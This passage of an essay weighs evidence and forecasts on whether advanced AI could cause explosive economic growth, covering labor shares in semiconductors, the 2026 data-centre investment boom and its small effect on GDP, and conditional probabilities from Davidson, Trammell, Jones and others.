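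A value of one would mean that no worker anywhere in the supply chain gets paid. Trammell says the good would then keep being produced even if everyone on Earth died. That holds only if the calculation also traces the production of long-lived machines, as his does when it follows a farm's spending back to the tractor company. National accounts class a tractor as investment, and if the calculation left out such purchases, a value of one would guarantee production only until the machines wore out.

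Labor's share of income in semiconductors matters most, because fully automated chip production could drive the automation of everything else. That share has stayed at about half. Chip factories already employ few workers relative to their output, but chip revenue also pays the engineers who design the chips and build the factory equipment, which is probably why the share hasn't moved. As in the weak-links model, the tasks that still need people can keep their share of income while machines take over the rest.

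The measure has two weaknesses as an early warning. Detailed figures for semiconductors come out only every five years, so they are always well out of date. The share would also rise if a chip designer with little competition raised its profit margin, even if machines had not replaced any workers.

### Why the signs may come late

Trammell compares Nordhaus's method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. The data series it uses move when machines already earn a large part of national income. They would give the least warning if AI first improved itself inside a few companies and only later spread to factories and shops.

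Partial automation may also have no effect on productivity. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI gave Trammell the example of writing him an email and then discussing it with him on a video call. An AI might write the email faster and better, but if it couldn't take the call, she would have to study its email beforehand, which would take longer than writing one herself. Productivity would not change until AI could do both tasks. Trammell concludes that the effects on growth could come later than a count of automatable tasks suggests, and then more suddenly.

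In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) takes Nordhaus's results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will start within about 20 years, but as weak evidence about the rest of the century. That doubt may not hold for the full 20 years, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation rises from its usual rate to almost 10% by 2040.

### The investment boom of 2026

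Investment in computing has grown a lot since Nordhaus wrote. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 shows investment in computers and related equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

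These shares are still small. In the earlier example, where consumption was flat and the number of robots bought doubled every year, GDP growth reached 30% only when robots made up about 37% of spending. At a share of 3.6%, equipment purchases that doubled every year would add about 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth.

The effect on US GDP has been smaller still. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of it went on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers and 10% of the spending on construction. In the model, the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3% in a little over two years. The gain rises to 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom, which made households richer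 and more willing to spend.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

One country's imports are another's exports, so they cancel out in world GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so extra spending worth 1.3% of its GDP is about a third of one percent of world GDP, before allowing for any other investment it displaced. Much of that production takes place in countries such as Taiwan and South Korea. These suppliers would also suffer more than the United States if the boom ended, according to Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics, in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). (Nvidia's missing exports are an exception,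 since they appear in neither country's GDP.)

If a country imported all its robots, buying them would add almost nothing to its GDP growth, but what they later produced would count. World GDP is therefore a better measure of a machine-building boom, and it is the measure Davidson forecasts.

Furman leaves out any gains from using AI. He thinks there may be signs of higher productivity, but calls them debatable and not large. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

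Other data don't yet suggest an industry that is reproducing itself. Such an industry would need many new factories, but Furman reports that US spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for costs. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Carollo and colleagues find rising prices for data-centre inputs such as memory chips. Machine prices rise at the start of both an industrial explosion in Binder's model and any ordinary investment boom, so higher chip prices are weak evidence for either.

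### What the forecasts are conditional on

Published probabilities of explosive growth range from almost zero to about a half, but they don't all refer to the same event.

| Forecast | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: world GDP growth above 30% by 2100 | None | Above 10% |
| Davidson: the same | AI that can replace people arrives in time | Above one-third |
| Davidson's reviewer: explosive growth in world GDP | AI can do every task | Near zero |
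| Davidson's reviewer: explosive growth in productivity | AI can do every task | About 20% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: widespread automation, then explosive growth by 2100 | None | About 50% |
| Trammell: a good in fixed supply permanently limits GDP growth to at most ten times today's rate | None | About one-third |
| Trammell: growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, for any reason | None | About 50% |

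Davidson gets his first figure by multiplying the one-third in the second row by a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time.

Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human service, stops growth from rising more than tenfold. In the remaining two-thirds of cases he expects full automation, with a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks below ten times today's rate. The total probability that growth stays below that level is therefore ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½. His median is close to the 30% threshold, but the upper half of his distribution is so wide that he is far from confident that growth will end up near it.

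The reviewer, the economist who brought up Jeff Bezos's refrigerators, expected output to grow so much more slowly than productivity because demand would shift to slow-growing goods and people would work less. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of the gain went into wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and might retire. Davidson answered that shorter working hours wouldn't reduce output if robots did the work, and the reviewer largely agreed.

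His near-zero estimate is hard to reconcile with his later concession that demand might hold up through a 100-fold rise in productivity, which is enough for more than 17 years of 30% growth. He expected productivity to rise much more slowly than that, but that expectation concerns the speed of technology rather than demand.

Benjamin Jones calls 30% annual growth very unlikely but doesn't give a probability. Besides bottlenecks, he points to the cost of replacing equipment and resistance from people who would lose from the change. If productivity doubled every two and a half years, aircraft, airports and pilots' skills would keep becoming obsolete, and the owners and pilots' unions would try to stop it.

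Jones and Davidson also disagree about what past growth implies. World growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900, which might suggest that another tenfold rise is due. Jones objects that these ratios depend on guesses about ancient growth. He argues that the solid fact is a rise of about three percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of nearly 30. Davidson accepts part of this, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. The reviewer uses the example of his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, to explain his skepticism of extrapolation without a theory.

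Economists who forecast long-run growth have predicted much lower growth. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the only growth data they were shown came from the 20th century, and the survey included nothing about advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at only about six out of ten.

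An average over many decades can also hide a period of explosive growth. Nine years of 30% growth and 71 years of 2% growth average 4.8% a year, so an expert who expected such a period could have given the same answer.

### Technology or weights

If two forecasters who disagree about GDP also disagree about how many robots the economy will have or how much energy it will use, their dispute is at least partly about technology or physical limits. If they agree on those quantities, their dispute is about spending shares.

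When AI will be able to do everything people do is a question of technology. One side in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate about explosive growth, gives an 80% chance that AI will match people in both generality and ability this century. Replacing Davidson's 30% with 80% would raise his overall probability from 10% to about 27%, with no change in his views about demand. Erdil and Besiroglu also seem to be uncertain mainly about technology and the pace of automation, since they doubt that a preference for human service or bad statistics would hold down measured growth.

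The reviewer's case against explosive GDP growth depends much more on spending weights than on technology. But his two probabilities don't separate these factors cleanly, because he also weights productivity growth by spending. If people spent nearly all their money on slow-growing goods, his measure of productivity growth would fall too, however fast the robots multiplied.

Trammell's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a permanent bottleneck covers both shortages that would limit the robots themselves and shortages that would limit only GDP. He doesn't divide the one-third between these cases, so anyone forecasting factory output or energy use should put the chance of a permanent limit below one in three.

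Progress in AI since 2021 is a good reason to raise the first of Davidson's two factors, the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century. It is a weaker reason to raise the second, the chance that such AI would cause explosive GDP growth. The second factor depends partly on what people would buy if they were a hundred times richer, and current spending data only cover people at today's incomes.
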